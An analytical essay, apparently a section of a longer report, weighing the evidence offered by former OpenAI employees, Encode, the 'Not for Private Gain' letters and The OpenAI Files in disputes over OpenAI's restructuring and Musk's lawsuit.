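Markov began with the dispute over whether Altman had known about the equity clause in the exit agreements. He concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees and, as Futurism quoted him, was "very likely lying to employees about a number of other important topics", including OpenAI's commitment to its Charter. Markov wrote that he came to see the Charter as a "smoke screen", meant "to attract and retain idealistic talent". OpenAI's restructuring plan further persuaded him that the Charter and the mission had been a "facade" all along.

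Altman's signature on the equity papers does not prove that he lied about the clause, and the later steps of Markov's argument have even less support. Even if Altman did lie, that is only limited evidence about the Charter. A person who lies to his whole staff about one thing is more likely to lie to them about another, so Markov was right to become more suspicious. But in May 2024 Altman was facing an embarrassing story, and a denial was a quick way to deal with it. To use the Charter as a facade, he would have had to keep up a pretence for years, either with the help of OpenAI's other leaders or without their noticing. OpenAI also published the Charter as an organisation, and one man's dishonesty is weak evidence about the intentions of everyone who wrote it and recruited with it.

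The restructuring plan is weaker evidence than Markov thought that OpenAI's leaders never meant the Charter. It does count against the idea that they were as committed to nonprofit control in 2024 as in 2018, but it does much less to show whether they had been insincere from the start or had changed their minds. Suppose, for illustration, that leaders who had never meant the Charter would have had an 80% chance of announcing such a plan, and that leaders who had meant it but then came under pressure to raise tens of billions of dollars would have had a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, which would barely change the mind of someone who started out undecided. Internal messages from 2018 to 2020 about how to use the Charter in recruitment would be far more useful.

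Markov's other charge, that the Charter did not restrain OpenAI, does not depend on anyone's intentions, so it would be easier to test. One could look for occasions when the Charter required a sacrifice, such as delaying a product or turning down money, and check what OpenAI did. The press accounts of his declaration mention no such occasion.

The threat of a perjury charge discourages people from inventing facts, but it makes little difference to these later steps, which are inferences. Markov wrote that the events "led me to believe" something about Altman, and that statement is true if he did believe it, even if the inference was wrong.

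Markov's employer, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI for customers and researchers and could benefit if a court delayed OpenAI's fundraising. OpenAI drew attention to this by noting that some of the signatories now worked there. But Markov told Goldman that he had more to lose than to gain. "I actually stand to lose a lot of money if Elon's lawsuit is successful," he said, explaining that OpenAI equity made up a large fraction of his life's savings.

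If that is accurate, the equity probably matters more than the job. One declaration would not noticeably raise a researcher's pay at Anthropic, while a fall in OpenAI's value would directly reduce Markov's savings. But he made this statement in a private message to a journalist, and it is unclear how much his pay at Anthropic depends on that company's value. The equity is a good reason to think he was sincere, but not to think he was right about the Charter, since people can lose money over a mistaken belief.

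### OpenAI's reply

In response, OpenAI told the press, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same." It said its for-profit business would become a PBC, "the same structure as other AI labs like Anthropic" and xAI. According to Goldman, OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman.

The first part of this reply did not address the signatories' main complaint, which was that the nonprofit would go from controlling the business to holding shares in it. They had not claimed that OpenAI would dissolve the nonprofit, and a nonprofit can survive such a change and keep its mission statement.

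The comparison with Anthropic and xAI was fairer. A PBC is a normal form for an AI company, and the comparison was awkward for Musk because he had founded xAI as one. It was also a little awkward for any signatory who worked for Anthropic while arguing that a PBC could not be trusted to put safety first. But neither company had started as a charity and used that status to recruit people. A person can consistently accept a job at a PBC and object when a nonprofit becomes controlled by one.

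OpenAI's more substantial argument was financial. Reuters noted that, besides citing its need for capital, the company argued that the nonprofit's stake would grow in value and pay for its charitable work. This would be a strong defence if the nonprofit's purpose were to fund good causes, but the signatories thought its purpose was to decide how OpenAI developed AGI, and more money does not compensate for losing that power.

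### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers addressed the request on 1 May 2025, in the first footnote of her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025). She wrote that the brief made "factual assertions" and did not help her decide the legal questions. The order lists the former employees' requests as docket entries 152 and 154 and closes both.

The judge's reason makes sense because she was deciding motions to dismiss, which OpenAI and Microsoft had filed. Piedmont Exedra's *Judge’s ruling gives Musk green light to press forward* explained that in such a motion, a defendant argues that the plaintiff has no valid legal claim even if every fact in the complaint is true. Further facts from former employees could not help Musk, because the judge was already taking his allegations as true for the purpose of the motions. They could not properly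 count against OpenAI either, because OpenAI had not yet had a chance to question the former employees.

In the same footnote, the judge also refused OpenAI's request for judicial notice of documents from Musk's earlier state court case, which would have meant accepting them without the usual proof, because she did not find them helpful to her analysis. She cancelled the hearing set for 28 May and decided the motions on the written arguments.

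The rest of the order did not decide whether anyone's account was true. The judge dismissed Musk's claim that his emails with the founders amounted to an express contract, but let him continue against OpenAI with claims of an implied contract, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. She had already allowed the charitable trust claim in March. The Volokh Conspiracy stressed that the court was asking only whether the plaintiffs had "plausibly alleged something legally actionable", and had yet to decide whether any fraud or breach had occurred. The refusal of the brief therefore hardly establishes that the former employees' claims were false.

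Even at a later stage, some of the brief would have had only a loose connection to Musk's claims. He accused the founders of making false promises to him in emails between 2015 and early 2019. A meeting in late 2020 came too late to have influenced his donations. The judge also considered timing when she dismissed his false advertising claim, partly because, by his own account, he had agreed to fund OpenAI in June 2015, months before the public announcement that he said had misled him. He had also helped write that announcement.

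The former employees' evidence could still be relevant to another question, whether OpenAI's leaders themselves treated nonprofit control as a commitment. A party usually presents such evidence by calling the person as a witness, so that the other side can cross-examine them. Campbell testified at the trial in 2026.

### Why Encode's brief fared better

The judge had accepted an earlier brief from Encode that reached much the same conclusion. Encode is a youth-led organisation that campaigns on AI policy and says it has more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of advanced AI models. On 27 December 2024, it asked to be heard in support of the part of Musk's injunction request that would have stopped the restructuring.

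The first of Encode's three arguments was that the public has an interest in safe AI. It cited a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Its second argument was that moving control to a PBC would replace a legal duty to the mission with a duty to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. As part of this argument, it raised the stop-and-assist commitment and Altman's message about cancelling equity.

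The third argument went further than anything that press reports attribute to the twelve. Encode argued that control over the development of AGI was a charitable asset, and that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing it. It cited OpenAI's warning to investors that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", and Altman's statement that AGI would "get built exactly once". Encode reasoned that if both were true, a payment in money or shares could not be a fair exchange. The argument is clever, but it depends on taking OpenAI's most dramatic statements literally. A valuer who thought AGI was an uncertain prospect could easily name a price, and the nonprofit would have to sell at some price if it needed the money to build AGI at all.

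The court heard Encode despite the defendants' opposition. Musk's side consented to Encode's request to file an amicus brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not, and Law360 lists a written opposition from Microsoft among the case documents. Encode told the judge that district courts have broad discretion over amicus briefs and generally use it liberally, and cited an earlier case in which she had let outside groups file.

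Timing is the most likely explanation for the different outcomes. Encode wrote almost entirely about the public interest, which a judge must consider when deciding on a preliminary injunction but not when deciding on a motion to dismiss. The kind of facts in each brief probably mattered as well. Encode took its facts, including the polls, from published sources that OpenAI could check quickly, while the twelve former employees described private conversations and meetings.

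The former employees might have had more success if they had filed in the winter, when the court was weighing evidence and lacked first-hand, sworn statements. In its March ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave little weight to newspaper articles about OpenAI's dealings with investors and remarked that xAI had not produced a single declaration from an investor. But statements from the former employees would probably not have won Musk his injunction against the conversion. In deciding that request, the judge mainly doubted whether his emails with the founders had created a charitable trust. The key exchange took place in September 2017, and none of the twelve joined OpenAI before 2018.

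## The open letters against the restructuring

On 17 April 2025, a second group that included former OpenAI employees wrote an open letter, Not for Private Gain, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The letter is mainly a legal argument, and almost nothing in it required inside knowledge. The organisers wrote again in May, after OpenAI had changed its plan, and in August they joined other campaigners in asking the company seven questions. OpenAI made its own case in a letter to California's attorney general.

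### Who signed

Thirty-five people and two organisations signed the April letter, and ten of the people had worked at OpenAI. Page Hedley, one of the organisers, worked there in 2017 and 2018. The other nine were Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Lowe, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry had also signed the brief in Musk's lawsuit, so seventeen former employees signed at least one of the two documents.

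All ten had left by the end of 2024. OpenAI published its plan on 27 December of that year, so few, if any, of them could have seen how the board reached it.

The other signatories included the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Michael Dorff, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Margaret Mitchell and Stuart Russell. Dorff has written a book about public benefit corporations. The lawyers' names probably deserve more weight than the former employees' in an argument about charity law, but the headlines mentioned the former employees first.

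Reporters disagreed about how many former OpenAI staff signed the letter. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine, leaving out Hedley, who is listed at the top, apart from the other former staff. Value the Markets' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* gives "Hedley and nine other ex-OpenAI workers", which matches the letter. *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links* (2025) gives more than 30 former staff, which is roughly the total number of signatories.

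SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025) misidentifies the April letter's supporters. It names Yoshua Bengio, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, none of whom is on the list, and counts 11 OpenAI staff, including four anonymous current employees. The writer probably confused the letter with the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, which 11 current and former OpenAI employees signed, according to Platformer. The error matters because current employees would have been valuable witnesses to the restructuring, and none signed the April letter.

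### Why no price would be enough

OpenAI's articles of incorporation state its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The signatories read this to mean that building AGI is only a means to that end, and that OpenAI has to put humanity's benefit first when the two conflict.

OpenAI's leaders had said much the same. "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI," Brockman told an interviewer in 2019. Under the Charter, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve it, and the stop-and-assist commitment would make little sense if the purpose were to build AGI first.

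In their letter to California a month later, OpenAI's lawyers described the mission in one place as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity" and in another as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". These goals are easy to confuse, but they are different. If OpenAI stopped competing in order to help a safer rival, it might well ensure that AGI benefits humanity without developing AGI itself.

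The signatories then cited *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have a "special duty" to advance that purpose. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose is *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's legal powers, even if directors with no personal interest in it approve. They argued that giving up control of OpenAI would pose such a threat, because that control lets the nonprofit decide how AGI is developed.

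If the signatories were right, a fair price would not fix the problem. They cited a California ruling that a charity may use contributions only for the purposes it received them for. By that reasoning, OpenAI's promise to spend money on health care, education and science did not answer their objection, however much good the money did. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

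The signatories' closest precedent was a Pennsylvania case from 2002. The trust behind the Milton Hershey School wanted to sell its controlling interest in Hershey Foods, the state's attorney general sued to stop it, and the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. The argument against giving up control is in one way stronger for OpenAI, because its nonprofit exists to influence the technology its company builds, whereas the Hershey trust existed to support a school. But a Pennsylvania decision does not bind officials in Delaware or California, and the signatories offered it only as "instructive".

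The April letter makes a better argument than the one Encode put to the court in December 2024, although Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was also a lead author of the letter. Encode's argument relied on the idea that money might mean little once AGI existed. The letter's argument requires only that the nonprofit's purpose concerns how AGI turns out, and that no sum of money could buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it already had.

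The signatories gave no evidence for their premise about influence, which is the weak point in their argument. A nonprofit with tens of billions of dollars could pay for safety research or buy stakes in several AI companies. That would probably give it less influence than controlling a leading AI company, but the comparison depends on OpenAI remaining a leader. If OpenAI's structure kept it from raising enough capital, the nonprofit would fully control a company that no longer had much influence.

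The signatories replied that keeping OpenAI ahead serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in front than with one of its rivals. They thought OpenAI differed from those rivals mainly in the nonprofit control it proposed to remove. They added that if the worry was a Chinese rival, OpenAI could offer its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the US government. Their argument works well against a plan to end nonprofit control, but less well against a plan that keeps the control and loosens the limits on investors.

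They also suspected that the nonprofit might receive nothing for giving up its control. This would happen if its shares in the new company were worth only as much as its existing economic interest. They could not be certain, because OpenAI had not said whether the independent valuation would assign a value to control.

### The six safeguards

The signatories listed six safeguards in a table and compared OpenAI's structure in April 2025 with the December plan. In short form:

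| Safeguard | Today | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, and the attorneys general can enforce it | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Rumoured no |
| Commitment to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default |
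| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown |

The two plain "No" entries follow from the duty of a PBC's directors to balance competing interests, which an attorney general who supervises charities cannot directly enforce. For the profit caps, the signatories relied on press reports that recent investments depended on removing them. For the ownership of AGI, they relied on what OpenAI had left out, reasoning that unless someone reserved AGI for the nonprofit, it would presumably belong to the company that built it and to its investors.

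The signatories admitted that they did not know what would happen to the board or the stop-and-assist commitment. This admission makes the rest of the letter's table more credible, but it also means the letter did not show that all six safeguards would disappear.

The "today" column describes the rules accurately but may overstate how well they worked. The signatories conceded later in the letter that the safeguards "were apparently not enough to prevent management from pushing to remove them". So, besides asking the attorneys general to block the plan, they asked for a board with its own staff and budget and for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision.

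One of the letter's best pieces of evidence is in a footnote. In 2019, a user of the forum Hacker News asked Brockman why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation. He replied, "We needed to custom-write rules", and listed a duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. So when OpenAI chose its structure, its leaders already knew about the public benefit corporation, the form they proposed in 2024, and thought it lacked the protections they wanted. They may have had good reasons for changing their minds, but OpenAI then owed the attorneys general an explanation of them.

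### Where the evidence came from

The letter has about ninety footnotes. Most cite OpenAI's articles and Charter, court decisions, Altman's testimony to Congress, interviews with him and Brockman, exhibits and filings from Musk's lawsuit, and newspaper reports. None of the main claims depends on something a signatory saw at OpenAI. The closest it comes to firsthand evidence is a citation of the twelve former employees' request to the court.

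The legal argument is stronger because anyone can look up its sources and OpenAI could hardly dispute its own articles. The interviews are weaker evidence. They show what Altman believed, or wanted listeners to believe, but a podcast remark is not legally binding, and the signatories could choose from years of remarks.

The sources matter more when the signatories turn from legal arguments to factual claims, in a list of six criticisms of OpenAI's conduct. They needed the list to argue against the idea that humanity would be better off if OpenAI won the race.

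| Criticism | Source |
|---|---|
| Safety testing had become less thorough | *Financial Times* report, April 2025 |
| OpenAI rushed safety tests to meet a release date | *Washington Post* report based on employees' accounts, July 2024 |
| OpenAI broke a promise of computing power for its safety team | *Fortune* report based on sources, May 2024 |
| OpenAI backed regulation in public and lobbied against it in private | *New York Times* report on the public position; *TIME* report on lobbying in the EU |
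| Altman said the world might soon need to reduce available computing power, while seeking trillions of dollars to build more | OpenAI blog post for the statement; *Wall Street Journal* report for the fundraising |
| OpenAI coerced departing staff into non-disparagement agreements | *Vox* report, May 2024 |

All six claims depend at least partly on journalism. The complaint about exit agreements has the best support, because *Vox* later published the contracts. The claims about testing and computing power depend on what people told reporters, and readers of the letter cannot tell how many people spoke or what they had seen.

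The letter's wording is stronger than it needed to be in two places. It refers to OpenAI lobbying against regulation, but *TIME*'s headline said the company had lobbied to "water down" the EU's rules, which is not quite the same, since a company can want a law and also want it weaker. The letter also describes Altman's prospective partners in the computing project as "U.S. adversaries" without naming a country.

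Seven of the ten former employees worked at OpenAI until 2024, the year in which the *Post* and *Fortune* published their reports. Some of them may have known first-hand whether the reports were right, but the letter does not say so. Confidentiality duties are a likely reason. Some signatories may also have been sources for the reports, though nothing in the letter suggests this. If they were, the newspaper report and the signature would count as a single piece of evidence. An insider's signature under a newspaper citation shows that the insider was willing to be associated with the claim. This is some evidence for the claim, but much weaker than a statement that the insider saw it happen.

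The signatories were comparing OpenAI with its competitors, but all six criticisms on their list are about OpenAI. Without similar evidence about Google, Anthropic or xAI, the list shows that OpenAI should not get the benefit of the doubt, but it cannot show that OpenAI is no better than they are.

The signatories anticipated that a sceptic might take OpenAI's behaviour under nonprofit control as evidence that the control was useless. They replied that the existing structure contains an enforceable commitment, and that the answer to a breach is "to enforce it". That is reasonable as a legal argument. It is also an appeal to the attorneys general to start acting, because a right to enforce a duty protects the public only if officials are prepared to use it.

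### The reply to OpenAI's revised plan

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The organisers responded with a letter, which The Star's *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan* (2025) dates to 12 May. Hedley was the only former OpenAI employee among its five signatories. The others were Calvin, Dorff, and Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

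*Not For Private Gain* (2025) acknowledged that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction", but predicted that the first two safeguards would still go "by default". OpenAI had now also confirmed that it would abolish the profit caps. It said the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

Their main point was that voting control would let the nonprofit replace the company's directors but not change their legal duties. The operating agreement of OpenAI's existing subsidiary put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have to balance the two, whoever had appointed them. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for favouring profit, the replacement would have the same legal duty in the same circumstances, and might have to make the same choice.

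The nonprofit would also have less control over daily decisions. Under the old structure it managed the business through a wholly owned company, whereas a controlling shareholder mostly elects directors and votes on major transactions. The letter quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's remark that shareholders' control is "often latent and indirect". The attorneys general would also have less oversight, because they supervise the nonprofit's board and could hold it responsible only for powers it still had. The authors also knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a PBC's public benefit since Delaware passed its PBC law more than a decade earlier.

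The argument about duties is probably too strong if it means that the nonprofit's control would be worthless. Balancing leaves directors a lot of discretion, and directors whom the nonprofit can remove will tend to use it differently from directors who answer to investors. But a safeguard that depends on discretion is weaker than a rule that the mission comes first, and the authors proposed writing that rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation as the directors' primary duty. They also proposed that OpenAI either give the nonprofit at least the powers it already had or set up some other independent means of enforcement.

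The authors said they were judging the default position under Delaware law because OpenAI had disclosed few details. Their "no by default" was therefore conditional, and OpenAI could have answered it by publishing better terms. Semafor's *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025) also reported that the group wanted more clarity and stronger safeguards. Dorff and Whitmer, two of the five, wrote in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* that OpenAI "must commit to more than what it has disclosed so far".

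### OpenAI's letter to California

OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 15 May in response to a 9 April petition from a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, rather than to Not for Private Gain. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quotes the petition's charge that OpenAI had "failed to protect its charitable assets". The petitioners focused on what the nonprofit should receive for its assets, as Goldman pointed out, while the former employees' group asked whether the nonprofit should give up control at all.

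Still, the lawyers' letter is the fullest statement of OpenAI's case from this period, and it addresses many of the same issues. The lawyers argued that OpenAI could pursue its mission only if it kept pace with companies that had no charitable purpose. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion that year, and Google planned to spend $75 billion. These companies were also offering researchers lucrative pay packages, while OpenAI could not offer ordinary shares. The lawyers warned that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI might end up with "a few powerful individuals and entities" that did not put the public first.

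OpenAI's position was closer to the signatories' than either side acknowledged. Both thought OpenAI was preferable to its rivals because of its charitable mission. They disagreed about how much of its legal structure OpenAI could give up before the mission stopped making a difference.

The lawyers were more specific about control than OpenAI had been ten days before. They said the nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them at any time for any reason. It would also have to consent to a sale of the company or a change in its mission. This settled a question the organisers had raised in their letter of 12 May, citing press reports that the power to dismiss directors was undecided. Whitmer told Obsolete that he was glad to hear it, but called the arrangement "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit already had.

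The lawyers confirmed what the organisers had said about directors' duties, writing that the PBC's directors "must balance" the mission against other interests, including those of shareholders. They presented this as a way to give investors accountability while the nonprofit kept the company faithful to its mission. The organisers wanted a commitment that the mission would come first when these interests conflicted, but the lawyers did not give one.

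Some of the lawyers' complaints were unfair, and Obsolete rightly called one of them puzzling. The lawyers wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was correct by 15 May, but the petitioners had written on 9 April, when the December plan still stood.

Obsolete was less careful about the lawyers' claim that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds. It first reported that the claim directly contradicted an earlier Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. A LessWrong reader objected that a round can attract more money than the company wants even if some investors decline, and Obsolete's author conceded that "contradicted" was too strong.

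The lawyers also cited the twelve former employees' court filing, writing that, as the group had "noted," the 2019 structure was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent" and a "fundamental safeguard" for the mission. The lawyers did not need to mention the filing, because the judge had refused it two weeks earlier.

This supports the brief's claim about recruitment better than another former employee's signature would have. A company's lawyers have little reason to endorse an opponent's account unless they think it is true or at least harmless. But OpenAI's lawyers were using the account to praise a structure that the company now intended to change, and they did not accept the conclusion that the twelve had drawn from it.

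### The argument over motives

The lawyers were much harsher about other critics. They wrote that OpenAI's "most powerful detractors", many of whom "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters", had "sponsored a false narrative" to help their own businesses. They named Musk and said that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". They did not accuse former employees of having a financial motive.

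A spokesperson had come closer to doing so in April, telling Goldman in response to Not for Private Gain that OpenAI's for-profit arm would be a PBC like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". After the article appeared, the group replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed its letter worked at Anthropic. OpenAI may have reused its answer to the brief, which Markov had signed.

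The group also responded to the suggestion of outside sponsorship in a statement to Obsolete. It said it was independent of other critics, no signatory worked for an OpenAI competitor, and it had taken no money from competitors, "including Elon Musk". These claims rested on the group's own word, but they were specific enough for OpenAI to disprove if false. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the petitioning coalition, complained that OpenAI was "implying that we are working with Musk" while sending the coalition's members friendly emails about partnership.

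Motives matter most when a reader has to take someone's word. OpenAI's own lawyers confirmed that Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance several interests, so motives matter little for that claim. They matter more for a list of criticisms, since a hostile author may leave out facts that favour the company.

The petitioners also claimed that the employees who supported Altman in November 2023 did so because they had financial stakes in OpenAI. The lawyers called this an "outrageous claim" with "zero support" and defended the employees' sincerity.

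A former employee who had signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman told Obsolete that the lawyers' denial was "a blatant lie". OpenAI had been in the middle of a tender offer, the person said, and "people had millions of dollars on the line, myself included". The person remembered many conversations about how the crisis would affect the sale, but also said that many colleagues had believed the company would not survive unless they signed.

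This is a single anonymous account, but it is first-hand and the speaker admits to an unflattering motive. It is enough to refute the claim of "zero support", but it does not show that money was the only motive, which is what the lawyers said the petitioners were alleging. A LessWrong commenter knew several people who had signed under heavy pressure without fully agreeing, but guessed that they were a minority. The commenter added that the board had dismissed Altman without explaining why. The employees probably had mixed motives, and neither the lawyers nor the petitioners had reason to say so.

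### The seven questions of August 2025

On 4 August, the April letter's lead writers published another open letter, this time addressed to OpenAI. They worked with The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations. Encode (2025) announced more than 100 signatories, including Hinton, the writer and actor Stephen Fry, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and nine "former OpenAI team members". The total later passed 10,000.

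Encode's phrase "team members" is vaguer than "employees". Futurism's *Demand and Deliver* describes both Hilton and Helen Toner as former OpenAI people, but Toner was on the board that dismissed Altman, not on the staff. The nine should not simply be added to earlier counts of former employees, partly because at least one of them, Hilton, had also signed the brief and the April letter.

The seven questions concerned:

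- whether OpenAI would keep its legal duty to put the charitable mission first;
- whether the nonprofit would lose power over the company;
- whether members of the nonprofit's board had financial conflicts of interest;
- what would happen to the caps on investors' profits;
- whether OpenAI would commercialise AGI;
- whether it would stay committed to its Charter;
- what the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its subsidiary contained.

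Most of what the August letter asked was not new. In April, Not for Private Gain had suggested thirteen questions to the attorneys general, who could investigate. The questions included what had changed since Altman praised the safeguards to Congress in 2023, and whether the board had approved investments that depended on restructuring. But OpenAI was free to ignore a public letter, so the August campaign depended on making it embarrassing for the company not to answer.

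A request for disclosure is a different kind of evidence from an allegation. People who ask OpenAI to publish its operating agreement commit themselves to little more than the view that the public should be able to read it, and they could hold that view even if they thought the revised plan was excellent. They don't have to vouch for a fact they may be wrong about, as they would by signing a statement that OpenAI rushed its safety tests. This makes such a letter easy to sign, which is probably one reason this one drew so many more names than the brief or the April letter.

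Ten thousand signatures are good evidence of public interest in the answers, but they are almost no evidence about OpenAI's conduct, because most of the people who signed could not have had private information about the company.

Some questions imply claims. When Not for Private Gain asked why safeguards that mattered in 2023 "became obstacles" by September 2024, the question assumed that OpenAI now saw them as obstacles. Publicity around a letter can also go further than the letter itself. In Encode's announcement, Calvin accused OpenAI of "playing a shell game with the keys to humanity's future", but the other signatories had not put their names to that accusation.

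A company's response is more useful evidence. If OpenAI had published the operating agreement, anyone could have compared its terms with those of the new company, whatever they thought of the people asking. Silence is harder to interpret, because a company with something awkward to hide would refuse to answer, but so might one whose lawyers had told it not to comment during confidential talks with two attorneys general. OpenAI was in such talks, so its silence in August was only weak evidence that the answers were bad.

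The organisers kept questioning OpenAI after the restructuring was complete. In Not For Private Gain (2026), published that September, they listed eight topics for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission. These included which decisions counted as "safety and security" decisions, how often the nonprofit's safety committee had delayed a model, and how OpenAI had prepared to honour the stop-and-assist commitment.

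## The OpenAI Files

On 18 June 2025, two months after the open letter to the attorneys general, two watchdog groups published *The OpenAI Files*, a website that gathers a decade of complaints about OpenAI. The Midas Project monitors AI companies, and the Tech Oversight Project monitors large technology companies. *The OpenAI Files* (2025) has no signatories. It quotes former employees' posts, interviews and letters, but unlike the twelve people who signed the brief, these employees did not agree on a text or choose what appeared alongside their words.

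### Who compiled it and what it covers

Tyler Johnston is the Midas Project's founder and only employee. Field reports in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* that Johnston had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and worked on the report for a month. The report has more than 50 pages and 10,000 words, with charts that include the publishers' best guesses at OpenAI's corporate structure and Altman's investments.

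Johnston told Field that The OpenAI Files was "an archival project" and that readers could draw their own conclusions. That description fits the work of collecting the material better than it fits the writing. The front page calls the restructuring "the final unmasking of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth". The OpenAI Files is an argument supported by references, and most readers will probably read it that way.

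The compilers sorted their material into four areas:

- **Restructuring:** OpenAI planned to remove the limits on investors' returns, its nonprofit might lose the authority it needed, and investors had pressed for both changes.
- **CEO integrity:** Colleagues had tried to remove Altman from earlier companies, he had misled OpenAI's board, and he had signed papers behind the exit agreements that he said he knew nothing about.
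- **Transparency and safety:** OpenAI had pressured departing staff into silence, hurried its safety tests and discouraged employees from raising concerns.
- **Conflicts of interest:** Directors had outside businesses that could gain from OpenAI's growth, and OpenAI had announced no recusals from the restructuring decision.

The proposed reforms come under three headings: responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. The publishers wanted OpenAI to keep the profit caps, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight. In *The OpenAI Files*, a summary for the financial site Oninvest, Filonov adds that they wanted a new investigation of Altman's conduct. He found most of the proposals obvious and asked who would make OpenAI adopt them. In June 2025 the two attorneys general could still press for the governance reforms, since neither had finished reviewing the restructuring.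 Probably only OpenAI's own board could have forced a new investigation of Altman.

### How much was new

Very little of the substance was new. Field wrote that news outlets had often covered the same things in individual stories, and Nolan reached a similar view. But Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that Johnston's sources also included confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company. The site's footer describes the contents as "publicly documented concerns", so these conversations probably helped him find and interpret public material more than they supplied new allegations.

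The Tech Oversight Project's press release for the launch, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), cites over 200 sources, "including testimonies from dozens of ex-employees". The site itself refers to "dozens of reports from former employees", which could come from fewer people, since one former employee can easily account for several reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, had spoken to the *New York Times* and signed both the court brief and the April letter. "Testimonies" may also suggest sworn statements, but most of these were not sworn.

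A collection like this is still useful because a regulator or journalist can find the original articles in one place, check them, and more easily compare a promise from 2019 with a plan from 2024. It can also reveal a pattern. If people at different companies who did not know one another made similar complaints about the same executive in different years, those complaints together are better evidence than any one of them alone.

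A collection of "documented concerns" will leave out the times OpenAI kept a promise against its own interests. The number of entries depends on how long the compilers searched as well as on how OpenAI behaved. To judge the total, readers would need a similar record of OpenAI's rivals, as they would for the April letter's list of criticisms.

The OpenAI Files quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement and its December 2024 plan side by side to contrast them. Like the April letter, it omits OpenAI's caveat about updating the structure, which would have weakened the contrast.

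Summaries of the Files can further obscure where its claims came from. The site links the phrase "culture of recklessness and secrecy" to a *New York Times* article of 4 June 2024. In the English version of Filonov's summary, OpenAI insiders "described to analysts" this culture, as if they had spoken to the compilers. Readers of that summary could easily have thought the claim came from a second set of interviews.

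### The press release and the site

The press release calls the Files an "investigative report". The release's most severe accusations are in a statement by Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project.

| Subject | Press release | Site |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's honesty | He "repeatedly lied to board members" | The same accusation, with two examples |
| Money | He "engaged in self-dealing" | He "downplayed" his financial interest, and directors have "seemingly unaddressed" conflicts |
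| Safety | He "refused to invest in product safety" | OpenAI hurried its tests and cut the time and resources for them |
| Nonprofit control | Managerial control could pass to a for-profit corporation | The nonprofit keeps control "in some limited sense" |

Haworth's charge of self-dealing goes well beyond the site's evidence. Self-dealing means using a position of trust for one's own gain, while the site mostly lists investments that could give Altman a motive to do this. Her statement about safety is also too strong. OpenAI may have spent too little on safety, but it did not refuse to spend, since it employed whole teams to test its models.

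"The OpenAI Files" states as bluntly as the press release that Altman lied. It gives two examples: that he told directors the legal team had approved an exemption from a safety process when it had not, and that he falsely told one director that another wanted a colleague off the board. Helen Toner, who was on the board that dismissed him, has said publicly that he gave directors inaccurate information about safety processes and lied to other directors to push her out. She is a named witness to what the board heard, but she was also a party to the dispute. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, disputed her account in *The Economist*. The compilers could have accurately attributed the claim by writing "Toner says that Altman lied."

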